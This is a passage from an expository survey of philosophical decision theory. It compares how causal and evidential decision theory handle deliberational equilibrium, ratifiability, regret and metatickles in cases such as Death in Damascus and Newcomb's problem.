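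When a decision has several equilibria, Arntzenius counts an act as rational only if it has some credence in at least one of the best. Gallow notes that this separates him from Skyrms and Joyce, whose advice depends on where the agent starts. In the earlier choice between a box that may hold 100 and a box that may hold 60, Arntzenius would have everyone take the first. That is the better result, but it fits badly with causal decision theory. An agent who is sure of taking the second box thinks the first is probably empty, and adopting a more hopeful forecast would not fill it.

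Joyce agrees that an agent should act from equilibrium, but he doesn't think causal decision theory needs an extra rule for this, since Full Information already leads the agent there. For an ordinary man who reasons step by step, a forecast of 0.2 is an early stage of his deliberation, so he isn't ready to leave yet.

Armendt thinks that both of them add something the theory doesn't need. On his view, causal decision theory always endorses whichever option is best by the agent's current beliefs. The man should flee if he stops thinking at 0.2 and stay if he stops at 0.8, and he may do either at 0.4375. People stop because they get tired, have other things to do, or are interrupted, and their choice is rational as long as they base it on everything they believe when they stop.

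Armendt argues that a theory is not at fault just because its advice keeps changing. An adviser who wavers for no reason is no use, but one who keeps receiving relevant news ought to update the advice. He also explains Egan's intuition that Mary must not shoot. People who consider her case take one step of deliberation (if she is going to shoot, she probably has the lesion) and stop there. Another step (if she is going to refrain, she probably doesn't have it) would move them back toward shooting, and Egan gives no reason for stopping after the first.

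The three views differ less in practice than this suggests. On all three, an agent who thinks long enough will end up at the tie, and Armendt believes Joyce would accept that an agent may stop early when further thought has significant downsides. The views differ about an agent who could keep thinking without any downside but stops before reaching the tie.

### What another round of thought is worth

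Armendt suggests treating further thought as one more option. At any moment the man can stay, flee, or think some more and then choose. Thinking more is rational when its expected utility, counting both its drawbacks and the choice it will lead to, is at least as high as that of acting now. The blackjack player expects to gain by looking at her card, so this rule requires her to look even without Full Information.

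Mary's case shows how the calculation works. On her first credences, shooting is worth 2. Suppose she can spend a minute imagining that she is about to pull the trigger, to see whether she feels an urge to go through with it. Suppose too that 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it feel this urge, and that once she knows whether she feels it, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion.

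| What she notices | Probability | Credence in the lesion | U(shoot) | What she then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An urge | 0.24 | 0.67 | −16.7 | Refrains, for 0 |
| No urge | 0.76 | 0.05 | 7.9 | Shoots, for 7.9 |

Thinking for a minute and then choosing is worth 0.24 × 0 + 0.76 × 7.9, or about 6. That is 4 more than shooting at once. If the delay itself lowers her expected utility by less than 4, she should take the minute. If it lowers it by more, perhaps because Alfred is about to leave the room, she should shoot at once.

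If she would instead spend the minute applying the Bayesian rule once more, she knows beforehand that she would still shoot afterwards. By her present credences, applying it again would gain her nothing, so it isn't worth any sacrifice.

Under this rule, therefore, Mary should keep thinking when it might turn up something she can't foresee, but she has no reason to spend time on rounds whose results she can predict. Full Information requires those rounds too, to keep her beliefs consistent, but only when she gives up nothing by doing them. Thinking nearly always takes time that a person could use for something else, so Armendt's position seems stronger for ordinary people. Joyce's principle describes what an agent with unlimited time would do.

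Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, considers acts that are signs of a state they do not cause. When such a sign might influence what the agent chooses later, it may be rational, under causal decision theory, to decline a free observation. This is never the case if the agent can control its later choices.

An agent may also be able to act without finding the exact equilibrium, which is easy to calculate in Damascus but hard in a problem with many options and untidy numbers. If the agent can see that deliberation is heading for a tie, it doesn't need to know the exact point at which the options tie. Armendt's advice is to "just pick". *Picking*, in Joyce's sense, means selecting among equally valued options by a process that reflects no reason for one over another, such as tossing a coin.

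This is only a rule of thumb. The agent has to recognise what kind of problem it faces, which may take a round or two of thought, and it can get this wrong. Someone choosing between the boxes worth 100 and 60 shouldn't just pick, because deliberating between them doesn't lead to a tie. With three or more options, the agent may first have to rule out those that would have zero credence at equilibrium.

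Armendt says all three accounts can endorse the rule, but it suits the other two better than his own. At 0.2 his theory endorses only fleeing. A man who tosses a coin at that point and stays in Damascus has chosen the city that looked worse to him at the time, unless foreseeing the tie had already changed his credences.

### Choosing what one will regret

At the stable point, Mary's credence in the lesion is 0.25, and shooting and refraining are both worth 0. Joyce holds that Mary may then do either, although she knows she will wish she had done the other.

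Arntzenius thought that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision. He named this principle after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. It has some appeal, because a person will know more after deciding than she does now, and it seems foolish to ignore what she will then think.

Joyce answers with the example of someone about to eat a bhut jolokia, an extremely hot chilli. An expert warns them that they will regret it, and they put the chilli down. The warning works because it lowers the value they now put on eating the chilli. Joyce accepts that foreseen regret rules out an option when knowing about the regret makes the agent now value the option less than an alternative. He denies that it counts against an option in any other way.

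In Mary's case, the regret she foresees doesn't make either option worse than the other by her present lights. Her forecast at the stable point gives shooting a credence of about 0.32. If she decides to shoot, she will value shooting at −16.7, and if she decides to refrain, she will value it at 7.9. The average of these, weighted by her forecast, is

0.32 × (−16.7) + 0.68 × 7.9 = 0,

allowing for rounding. This is the value she puts on shooting now. Her present valuation already takes account of everything she might come to think, so marking shooting down again for the regret would count it twice.

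She also doubts that her regrets would be justified. Whether she has the lesion is already settled, and she puts the chance that she does at 25%. If she shoots, her regret will be *warranted*, in Joyce's sense, only if she has it. If she refrains, her regret will be warranted only if she lacks it, which has a chance of 75%. Shooting with the lesion would leave her 30 worse off than refraining, while refraining without it would leave her 10 worse off than shooting. The expected loss is therefore 7.5 in both cases, so the lower chance of warranted regret is no reason to shoot.

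Someone might object that Mary can't rationally choose an act that she would take back if she could. Joyce replies that if she can take it back, she hasn't finished deliberating, and her second thoughts lead her back to the tie. If she can't, she has to choose with the information she has before she acts.

The position is harder to accept when the correlation is nearly perfect. Suppose 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and 0.1% of people without it do. Mary's credence in the lesion is still 0.25 at the stable point. But if she shot, she would become about 99.7% sure that she had the lesion and would miss, and if she refrained, she would become even surer that she could have hit. Joyce still holds that she may do either. He grants that nearly everyone who shoots misses, but replies that nearly everyone who refrains passes up an excellent chance to kill Alfred.

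On average, those who shoot end up with about −29.9 and those who refrain end up with 0. This is a good argument for refraining if you take only one box in Newcomb's problem because people who do so leave richer. A causal decision theorist rejects that reasoning in Newcomb's problem, so she can't consistently use it in Mary's case. Joyce suspects that such cases bother people instead because so tight a correlation makes it hard to believe that Mary is free to do either. If she isn't free, she has no decision to make, and a theory can't be wrong about what she should decide.

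### Mixed acts

Arntzenius hoped to avoid regret altogether with a *mixed act*, which gives each option a certain probability. Usually this means letting a random device choose. Arntzenius thought that people rarely have such a device, and that if they did, using it would be a different option in a different problem. He tentatively proposed that to perform a mixed act is to have certain act credences at the end of deliberation. The man in Damascus performs the right mixed act by ending up 0.4375 confident that he will flee. Since his credences don't change when he settles on this, he has no reason to wish he had settled on something else.

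He still ends up in one city or the other, and then he will wish he were elsewhere. Plommer thinks this is a serious objection, but he has a more basic one, which he introduces with a bet. A shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and a fair coin toss decides whether both are cats or both are dogs. Betting 100 at even odds that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is betting 100 that he is a dog. A friend then proposes that Tom's species should decide which bet you make. If Tom is a cat, you must bet that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, you must bet that Tim is a cat. You are certain to lose, because the brothers are the same species. The friend could defend this arrangement by averaging the values of the two fair bets, but that ignores the connection between Tom's species, which picks the bet, and Tim's, which decides who wins it.

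Plommer thinks Arntzenius makes the same mistake. Suppose a game-show host predicts which of two boxes a contestant will open and puts 100 in the other one. Opening box A also earns a bonus of 10. At equilibrium the contestant is 11/20 confident of opening A, and opening either box has an expected value of 55. Now consider the mixed act of opening A with probability 11/20 and B otherwise. If the host foresees which box the contestant will actually open, however the contestant comes to open it, the 100 is always in the other box. The contestant then gets only the bonus, 11 times in 20, so the mixed act is worth 5.5 rather than 55, the average of the values of opening each box.

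The general formula uses the value of each act on the supposition that the agent performs it:

U(mixed act) = p · U(A | A) + (1 − p) · U(B | B),

where p is the probability that the mixture gives to A. In Damascus, with a book that is right nine times in ten about where the man ends up, fleeing is worth 1 to a man who is sure he will flee, and staying is worth 2 to a man who is sure he will stay. The mixed act at 0.4375 is therefore worth about 1.6, and going outright to either city is worth 5.5. The man would regret the mixture as soon as he had settled on it.

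A mixed act can be ratifiable if the predictor foresees only its probabilities and not which act results. Otherwise, Plommer concludes, nothing in these problems is ratifiable, and since nobody can be required to do the impossible, ratifiability can't be a requirement of rational choice. This supports Joyce's claim that the man may choose either city, but it also shows that Joyce was wrong to say the man may choose any mixture of them.

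This correction is odd, because a man who rejects the mixture and resolves to go to one city outright still has to choose which one. If Death foresees where he will go however he decides, Death has foreseen that choice too.

Plommer also asks how anyone carries out a choice that looks worse as soon as they have made it. One possibility is that the agent's credences stay at equilibrium until it is too late to change course. This isn't very plausible, since someone who sees their hand moving towards a button will surely become more confident that they will press it. The other possibility is that the agent goes ahead even though the choice now looks like a mistake, and Plommer doesn't see why a rational agent would do that. The difficulty is worse for a man riding a camel to Aleppo, because the ride takes all night and every mile makes Damascus look safer. If he can still turn round, then by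 Joyce's reasoning he hasn't chosen yet.

### When the credences at the tie are lopsided

It matters whether an agent's equilibrium credences are only beliefs or also guide what it does, most clearly when those credences are far from even. Solomon discusses such a case, devised by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. The agent can take box A, box B, or an envelope containing 40. A good predictor has put a total of 100 in the boxes, placed to frustrate her. If it expected her to take A, it put the 100 in B, and vice versa. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put 50 in each box.

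The causal expected utilities of the two boxes always add up to 100, so at least one box is worth 50 or more, and the envelope never has the highest causal expected utility. As she deliberates, her credence that she will take the envelope falls to zero. She is left with a tie between the boxes, picks one, and usually finds it empty. Spencer and Wells think it is obvious that she should take the envelope.

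Solomon makes the agent averse to risk, again by squaring the probabilities of doing better than the worst outcome, and gets a different result. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the agent settles at a credence of about 0.85 in taking the envelope and 0.07 in taking each box, and all three options are worth 40 to her. She may pick any of the three if these credences are only beliefs, but if they describe a mixed act, she will take the envelope most of the time, which comes closer to what Spencer and Wells wanted. Plommer's objection applies to that second reading, however, because the predictor foresees what she finally takes.

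Risk aversion sometimes removes the tie. In Solomon's version of the Psychopath Button, an agent who is neutral about risk settles at a credence of about 0.05 in pressing, while a risk-averse agent settles at zero and so has no tie to break. Risk aversion makes no difference in the original Damascus case, because both cities carry the same risk.

### When indecision is dangerous

Plommer's point is also a problem for anyone who requires a rational agent to reach equilibrium. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz imagines that Death predicts firm decisions with 60% accuracy but always predicts correctly what an undecided person will do. A man who makes up his mind has a 40% chance of living, while one who stays undecided has none, so he had better make up his mind. But neither city is ratifiable, because whichever he decides on, he will think the other would have given him a 60%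 chance.

One could reply, as Arntzenius does, that being undecided is only having certain credences, and doesn't lead to one act or another. Schwarz dislikes this answer because he wants a decision theory to connect beliefs and desires with behaviour closely enough that someone could build an ideal agent by following it. The answer may not solve the problem anyway. Suppose that Death's sister is watching and will strike the man down at once if he ends up unsure what he will do. It still seems better for him to pick a city than to reason himself into uncertainty.

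Gallow raises a further difficulty in a comment on Schwarz's post. If remaining undecided is a third option that always ends in death, Skyrms's kind of model has an equilibrium in which the agent gives this option no credence and each city a credence of one half. But being in that equilibrium looks the same as being undecided, so the theory would both require indecision and forbid it. Gallow concludes that believers in deliberational equilibrium shouldn't count indecision as an option. Schwarz agrees, but he thinks any theory that recommends indecision still has to take its dangers into account.

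Schwarz isn't sure what to say about these problems. He suggests that every choice in them may be irrational, that decision theory may offer no guidance, or that there may be no fact of the matter about what is rational. He is tempted to say that the man should firmly choose a city, because whatever counts against one city counts equally against the other.

Death's sister is a serious problem for Arntzenius, who requires a rational person always to be in equilibrium. The case is much less serious for the other two. Under Full Information, an agent need only use evidence that is freely available, and the sister has attached a very heavy penalty to reaching the tie. Armendt's agent goes to whichever city looks safer at the moment.

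Schwarz's other example is harder. The god Dionysos has predicted whether the man will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he is waiting in that city to give the man an unpleasant evening. If he predicted Homs, he is about to release a gas that will kill everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. Whatever Dionysos predicted, another god will torture the man if he goes to Homs.

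| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable option, because if the man decides to go there, the gas is probably on its way to the other cities, and torture is better than death. Going there still seems crazy. Schwarz can imagine defending it as people defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem: Dionysos saw that the man was rational and gave him terrible options, and the man can only make the best of them. But Schwarz also considers letting the man first choose "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single option, and only afterwards choose between the two cities. On the supposition that he takes the combined option, it would easily beat Homs.

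Joyce comments on a similar puzzle of Anil Gupta's, in which someone with a strong urge to smoke can choose a cigar, a cigarette or nothing. Only abstaining is ratifiable, but people who want cigars would be a little better off with cigarettes, people who want cigarettes would be a little better off with cigars, and both would be much worse off with nothing. Joyce thinks that abstaining would be crazy for someone who is nearly sure to smoke, because its expected utility on present credences is so low. By the same reasoning, a man who expects to go to Aleppo or Damascus but has no idea which values each at −0.5 and Homs at −10, so he may pick either of the first two. But the first forecast decides where deliberation ends in this case too, because a man who starts out 0.9 confident of going to Homs values it at −19 and the others at about −22.6, and more thought will only make him surer of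 going there.

### The price of advice that stays fixed

Some philosophers, including Gallow, would rather have a theory whose advice doesn't depend on the agent's forecast at all. Causal decision theory permits the man in Damascus to flee while he expects to stay, but stops permitting this as soon as he acts on the permission. Gallow doesn't think such a permission is worth having.

He gives the example of a choice between three doors. Door P always pays 100 and door X always loses 100. Door Q pays 101 if a perfect predictor expected the agent to choose X, and nothing otherwise. According to causal decision theory, an agent who currently thinks she will probably choose X should choose Q. But P is the sensible choice, because X is terrible and Q is empty unless she chooses X.

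A theory with fixed advice, in Gallow's sense, ranks the options using only the value of each option in each state and the probability of each state given each option. Evidential decision theory and Arntzenius's theory both do this. Gallow proves that no plausible theory of this kind can satisfy Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Gallow's causal version of the principle concerns a proposition E whose truth the agent can't influence. If options A and B are equally rational supposing that E is false, then A is at least as rational as B overall exactly when A is at least as rational as B supposing that E is true. For example, suppose neither side of a bet will pay if the world ends tonight. Someone deciding whether to take the bet can then ignore that possibility.

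Two versions of the Damascus story bring out the conflict. Survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the ride costs nothing.

In the first version, one in five entries in Death's book is Aleppo by default, whatever the man is going to do, and the rest are perfect predictions. If his entry is a default, staying saves him and fleeing to Aleppo kills him. If it is a prediction, the two cities are alike, and a theory with fixed advice must rank them equally. By the Sure Thing Principle, staying is therefore better overall.

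In the second version, the book never contains a default, but Death may be on leave. The probability that Death is on leave is 0.4 given that the man stays and 0 given that he flees, though his choice doesn't cause Death to be on leave or at work. If Death is on leave, a deputy tosses a fair coin to decide whether the man lives, whichever city he is in, so the cities are equally good. If Death is at work, the cities are again exactly alike. By the Sure Thing Principle, they are therefore equally good overall.

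The values of the two options are nevertheless the same in both versions:

| | Supposing that he stays | Supposing that he flees |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying | 0.2 | 1 |
| Value of fleeing | 0.8 | 0 |

Gallow argues that, for someone who is neutral about risk, a theory with fixed advice should depend only on these four numbers. It must then give the same verdict in both versions, but the Sure Thing Principle requires different verdicts. Apart from neutrality about risk, the proof assumes only that the theory ranks all the options, and that an option is irrational if its best result is worse than the worst result of every alternative. Gallow also shows that a weaker version of the principle fails, which applies only when A and B would have the same outcome if E were false. That proof also assumes that an agent may ignore a hopeless option like door X when choosing.

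Gallow concludes that anyone who wants fixed advice must give up the principle. That is hard for a causal decision theorist to accept, because in the second version the man would have to let the chance that Death is on leave affect his choice of city, even though his choice makes no difference if Death is on leave.

Gallow says that Joyce's theory also conflicts with the principle, even though its advice isn't fixed. In the first version of the story, a man who follows Joyce's theory settles at a credence of 0.375 in fleeing and finds the cities equally good, but the principle favours staying. Joyce could answer that at 0.375 the man would rather flee, supposing that his entry isn't a default, because he thinks it more likely that the entry reads Damascus. Whether he violates the principle then depends on whether "equally rational supposing that E is false" refers to his present credences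 or to the ones he would settle on if he learned that E was false. Armendt doesn't need this defence, because his theory uses only present credences and satisfies the principle at every stage of the man's deliberation.

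## Does the same deliberation change what evidential decision theory recommends?

Evidential decision theory weights each state by its probability given the option. If those conditional probabilities stay fixed, the theory recommends the same option whatever the agent expects to do, and in Newcomb's problem the agent will favour one box however long it thinks. But Richard Jeffrey, who developed the theory, came to believe that deliberation changes the conditional probabilities too. In a 1981 paper that Huttegger quotes, Jeffrey wrote that a choice rests on "my final credence and desirability functions" and not on the initial ones, where desirability is his word for evidential expected utility. Taking one box may at first be good evidence that the million is there, but by the end of deliberation the agent may know its own mind so well that the act gives no further evidence. If so, an evidential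 decision theorist will take both boxes, as a causal one does.

### How an act can stop being a sign

In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher seriously suggested that a gene, similar to Susan's condition, might cause both smoking and lung cancer. He was wrong, but Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* uses his suggestion to show how a correlation can disappear. A smoker is 30% confident of having the bad version of the gene. People with the bad version have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. For people with the good version, the chances are 50% and 1%. Suppose a life without cancer is worth 100 with smoking and 95 without it, and a life with cancer is worth 1 with smoking and 0 without it.

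| What the smoker knows | Chance of cancer if they continue | Chance of cancer if they quit | V(continue) | V(quit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the statistics | 0.093 | 0.025 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| They have the bad version | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| They have the good version | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99.0 | 94.1 |

Under the evidential formula, a smoker who knows only the statistics should quit. But a smoker who knows which version they have should continue, whichever it is, because smoking then gives them no further evidence about their risk.

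Few people know their genes, and nobody in Newcomb's problem can see into the box. Philosophers call an inner signal of such a hidden state a *tickle*. If your little finger tickled exactly when the million was in the box, you could tell from the tickle whether it was there, and your choice would give you no further evidence. In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a *metatickle*, knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, that is just as good.

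Eells assumed that some common cause C lies behind both the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice. A rational agent chooses on the basis of its beliefs and desires, so C can affect the choice only by affecting them. Let T be a full description of those beliefs and desires, and A the act. Once T is given, C makes no further difference to the act:

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C).

Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so

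P(C | T and A) = P(C | T).

An agent who knows T therefore learns nothing about C from its own act, and so nothing about the box. The two formulas then use the same probabilities and recommend the same act.

This defence requires a lot of the agent. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) sets out the conditions: the agent's choices must depend only on its beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and it must know this and be sufficiently aware of all three. There is also a technical difficulty, because an agent that knew it would take both boxes would give taking one box a probability of 0, and the evidential formula assigns no value to an act with probability 0. Skyrms therefore compares the two formulas as the agent *approaches* a decision, so how the agent reaches that decision matters.

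### Skyrms's objection

Jeffrey's chapter models the approach by treating the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast as separate draws from one urn, which holds tickets marked "one box" and "both boxes" in an unknown proportion. The proportion represents the kind of person the agent is. If every proportion is equally likely at first, the probability that the million is there is 2/3 given that the agent takes one box and 1/3 given that it takes both.

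As the agent deliberates, it becomes surer of what is in the urn. Once it is convinced that nearly all the tickets are marked "one box", drawing the other kind would look like a fluke and would reveal little about the predictor's draw. The gap between the two conditional probabilities shrinks from 1/3 at the start to 1/(t + 3) at stage t. Taking one box is better than taking both by

1,000,000 × gap − 1,000,

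so the options tie when the gap is 0.001, at stage 997. After that, both boxes look better.

Jeffrey's model just assumes that the agent keeps getting more certain of its choice. Skyrms had asked in 1982 what would happen if the agent's forecast moved towards whichever option currently looked better. Following Eells and Jeffrey, he let the gap shrink continuously to zero as the agent became certain of either choice. In the urn example, for instance, the gap is q/(1 + q), where q is the agent's credence in the option it thinks less likely.

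Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in taking both boxes. The gap is 1/3, and taking one box looks better by about 332,000, so the credence falls. At 0.1, the gap is about 0.09, and taking one box still looks better by about 90,000. The credence keeps falling until it reaches 1/999, where the gap is 0.001 and the options tie. Below that, the gap would be smaller, taking both boxes would look better, and the credence would rise again. The credence therefore settles at 1/999, leaving the agent nearly sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

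The other stable end point is certainty of taking both boxes. In this example, the agent reaches it only if it starts out more than 998/999 confident of taking both, because only then is the gap already small enough for taking both to look better. From any lower credence except exactly 0, it ends up at 1/999.

An agent with a credence of 1/999 in taking both boxes is still undecided, and the figure is that small because of the sums of money involved. If the transparent box held 100,000 dollars, the options would tie at a gap of 0.1, and the agent would get stuck with a credence of 1/9 in taking both. With either sum, the evidential formula ranks the options equally where the agent gets stuck, so it seems to permit taking one box, which causal decision theory forbids.

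Eells replied that agents also feel some urgency to act, which pushes them out of indecision late in deliberation. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of the beliefs and preferences that evidential decision theory evaluates, so Eells has in effect proposed a new theory. It is also unclear why urgency would push an agent towards taking both boxes when it is already nearly sure it will take only one.

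### Letting the correlation fade by its own rule

Huttegger thinks Skyrms's model went wrong by making the correlation between the act and the box depend on the agent's forecast of its own choice. In the model, the correlation vanishes only when the agent becomes certain what it will do. Deliberation can therefore stop at a tie between the acts while the act is still evidence about the box, even though the agent could learn more by thinking further about its inclinations. Eells's idea was that by the end of deliberation the agent would have learned all it could about its inclinations, whether or not it had become certain what it would do.

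Huttegger therefore keeps Skyrms's rule for the forecast and adds a separate rule, the *independence dynamics*, for the two conditional probabilities P(M | one box) and P(M | both boxes), where M is the presence of the million. The higher one falls and the lower one rises until they are equal, and they stay equal from then on.

Suppose the two probabilities start at 0.9 and 0.1 and the gap between them halves every minute. (Huttegger doesn't specify a speed.) For the first nine minutes taking one box looks better, so the agent becomes more confident that it will take one. After nine minutes the gap is about 0.0016 and taking one box is ahead by about 560. After ten minutes the gap is about 0.0008 and taking both is ahead by about 220. The gap keeps shrinking, so taking both stays ahead, and the agent becomes more confident that it will take both until it is sure.

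The agent passes through a tie without stopping, because the correlation keeps fading while the forecast is briefly unchanged. Even if the fading also paused at the tie, the slightest further loss of correlation would move the agent towards taking both boxes. An agent moves directly towards taking both boxes if it starts with no correlation, or if taking both is the better sign at the start. Every starting point therefore leads to the same choice, with one exception: an agent certain of taking one box remains certain if it uses a rule, like the Bayesian one, that can't raise a credence of 0.

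The two rules don't determine what the agent finally believes about the money. If the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1, they must meet at 0.5, but Huttegger regards this result as an artefact of a simplifying assumption. Under other assumptions, the agent can end up convinced that the opaque box is empty, though it takes both boxes in every case.

### What has to be true for the correlation to fade

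Huttegger allows that deliberation may not remove the correlation. If an agent's thoughts keep returning to the same point, the agent may learn nothing from them. An agent may also believe that the predictor knows something about how it chooses that it can't discover by introspection. Such a belief needn't be irrational, but an agent who holds it doubts that it acts with *integrity*. Huttegger uses this term for choosing purely on the basis of one's credences, one's utilities and the decision rule one accepts. Huttegger's reconciliation covers only agents who act with integrity or come close enough to it.

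With the usual sums of money, the probabilities of the million given one box and given both must be very close before evidential decision theory recommends taking both. Suppose that after deliberating, the agent still puts them at 0.501 given one box and 0.499 given both. The correlation is tiny, but taking one box still has an expected payoff 1,000 higher. The setup of Newcomb's problem encourages the agent to believe that the predictor has some insight the agent lacks, and even a little such insight is enough to keep it taking one box.

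David Lewis made a related objection to Eells. Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent who knew its own mind couldn't face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Huttegger answers that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that causal decision theory also makes demands that real people may fail to meet. This answer is partly fair, but in Newcomb's problem the causal formula favours taking both boxes even for someone with no self-knowledge.

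Skyrms proves that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation can make the causal and evidential values agree in the limit from every coherent starting point. The proof uses an agent who faces the Nice Demon, whose rewards are 1 and 2, and is completely certain that the demon's prediction is right. If deliberation raised the agent's credence in a wrong prediction above 0, a bettor could exploit the agent by getting a bet on a wrong prediction for nothing and selling it back later at a positive price. The probabilities of the states given the acts therefore can't change, and the evidential values stay at 1 and 2 until the agent decides. But if the agent settles on the first act, the causal values are then 1 and 0. Similarly, an agent in Newcomb's problem who is certain that the predictor is right can't coherently let the correlation between its choice and the prediction fade. Skyrms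 allows that defenders of Eells might rule out such certainty as a starting point, and Jeffrey found it very hard to believe in.

Jeffrey later drew a more radical conclusion from cases like Fisher's, arguing in *Decision* that Newcomb problems aren't really decision problems. If a hidden state governs both the act and what the agent cares about, the agent is trying to discover how its mind is already made up. Jeffrey compares these problems to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that always climbs yet returns to its starting point, where each step looks fine but the whole is impossible.

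### When neither option dominates

Even if the correlation fades completely, the agent may end up doing something that causal decision theory would have advised against at the start. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, shows this with a case in which neither option is better in every state. A woman at the cinema would love some popcorn, but she is nearly sure that it has sold out and that she won't go to look. The manager, a good predictor, stocks popcorn only for people who will come for it. (This is a variant that Sobel mentions; the main version uses a subliminal advertisement.)

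Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, while staying in her seat is worth −1 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. The probability of popcorn is 0.9 if she goes and 0.01 if she stays, and she is 2% confident that she will go. Her credence that there is popcorn is then about 0.03, so going has a causal value of about −9.4 and staying has one close to 0. Going has an evidential value of 8.

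If she deliberates with the causal formula, she stays in her seat. With the evidential formula, she becomes more confident that she will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. The correlation may then fade, leaving her nearly sure that there is popcorn whether she goes or not. At that point the causal formula also favors going, but only because evidential reasoning has changed the beliefs it uses. Sobel thinks she should clearly have stayed. Replying that people who go usually get popcorn repeats the one-boxers' argument.

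Death in Damascus has no dominant option either. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies Huttegger's two rules to the version in which the ride counts against fleeing. With the utilities used earlier, let s be the probability that the book lists Aleppo if he stays, and f the probability that it lists Aleppo if he flees. Then

V(stay) = 1 + 10s,

V(flee) = 10 × (1 − f),

and the two are equal when s + f = 0.9.

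Khan assumes the two probabilities move towards each other at the same speed and meet at their average. Their sum then never changes, so whichever city looks better at the start looks better throughout.

| s at the start | f at the start | Sum | Where they meet | Where deliberation ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Certain of staying |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.425 | Certain of fleeing |
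| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.45 | Wherever his forecast began |

A causal deliberator who trusts the book as in the first row settles at a credence of 0.4375 in fleeing, with the cities tied. The evidential deliberator can end up there only if he starts there with a sum of exactly 0.9, or if the two rules run at speeds that bring him to that same point. Khan considers both routes too contrived to count as a reconciliation.

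How the correlation fades matters in Damascus but not in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the options tie when the difference between the two conditional probabilities is 0.001, so any process that shrinks the difference to zero must take it past the tie. In Damascus, the tie depends on the sum of the two probabilities, which can stay the same while the difference disappears.

It can matter a great deal. Suppose that f falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while s stays the same. Khan finds this kind of path less rational, since the man has no reason to trust one probability more than the other, but Huttegger's rule doesn't clearly exclude it. The man is now 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, whatever he does. He becomes certain of fleeing, and because the correlation can't return, he still expects to live. Yet nine in ten people who flee meet Death in Aleppo. A causal deliberator keeps treating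 his inclinations as evidence about the book, which stops him from settling on a city.

### Using the beliefs one would have after choosing

Evidential deliberators who follow Huttegger's rules end up closer to causal decision theory. Causal decision theorists can also move toward evidential decision theory, if they value each option using the beliefs they would have after choosing it. Gibbard and Harper proved that this turns the causal rule into the evidential one, as it did when Mary supposed she had already shot, and Fusco builds on their proof. Skyrms gets the same result without using statements about what would happen if an act were done. Once the agent supposes that it takes A, its credence in each state K becomes P(K | A), the weight the evidential formula gives K.

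The values in Newcomb's problem show where the change comes in, again with a predictor who is right nine times in ten.

| | By the beliefs that follow taking one box | By the beliefs that follow taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking one box | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Value of taking both | 901,000 | 101,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes is better by 1,000. Taking one box comes out better only if the agent compares the 900,000 in the first column with the 101,000 in the second, which means valuing the two options by different beliefs. An agent makes that comparison if it uses the evidential formula, or if it values each option by the beliefs that would follow it.

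Jeffrey's test for ratifiability differs from this advice, although his slogan, "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen", sounds similar. In Jeffrey's test, the agent supposes a single decision and compares the options within that one column, valuing every act in light of the decision. Jeffrey still used the evidential formula to value the acts, so the test works only if the act gives no evidence beyond what the decision gave. Sobel reports a version of the prisoner's dilemma, due to Bas van Fraassen, in which the act does give further evidence. Whatever would keep one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably keep the other from doing so too. Even supposing that a prisoner has decided to confess, staying silent is therefore evidence that the other is silent, and its value is about −1, compared with −4 for confessing. Only silence is ratifiable,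 although Jeffrey was sure that confession was the right choice. By 1983 Jeffrey had given up the claim that ratifiability always gives the right answer. Sobel finds van Fraassen's version implausible but thinks the popcorn case refutes the claim anyway.

The proof that the causal rule collapses into the evidential one also assumes that an agent *conditionalizes* on its act, which means that its new credence in anything is its old credence in that thing given the act. Fusco would prefer to reject this assumption for beliefs about what chances an act would bring about. Coming to accept something doesn't always work by conditionalizing. For instance, someone who comes to accept that it might rain should give rain some credence, but conditionalizing can't raise a credence of 0. Fusco suggests that after acting, an agent should adopt as its credences the chances that it expected the act to bring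 about.

This blocks the collapse, but it seems to leave Mary too confident that she will hit. Before acting, she is 80% confident that shooting would produce a hit, so by Fusco's rule she should still be 80% confident once she has decided to shoot. Yet two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion and miss. Fusco presents the rule only as a start.

A causal decision theorist can use later forecasts without using the evidential formula. However late the forecast, the agent values every option by the same credences, as Joyce's Mary does, so using later forecasts never becomes the evidential comparison. As the man in Damascus becomes sure that he will flee, the value of fleeing approaches 1 and the value of staying approaches 10. If he becomes sure that he will stay, staying is worth 2 and fleeing 9. The evidential formula compares the 1 for fleeing with the 2 for staying and so recommends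 staying, but no single forecast gives his two options those values.

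## What if good evidence predicts one choice and the agent's reasons favour another?

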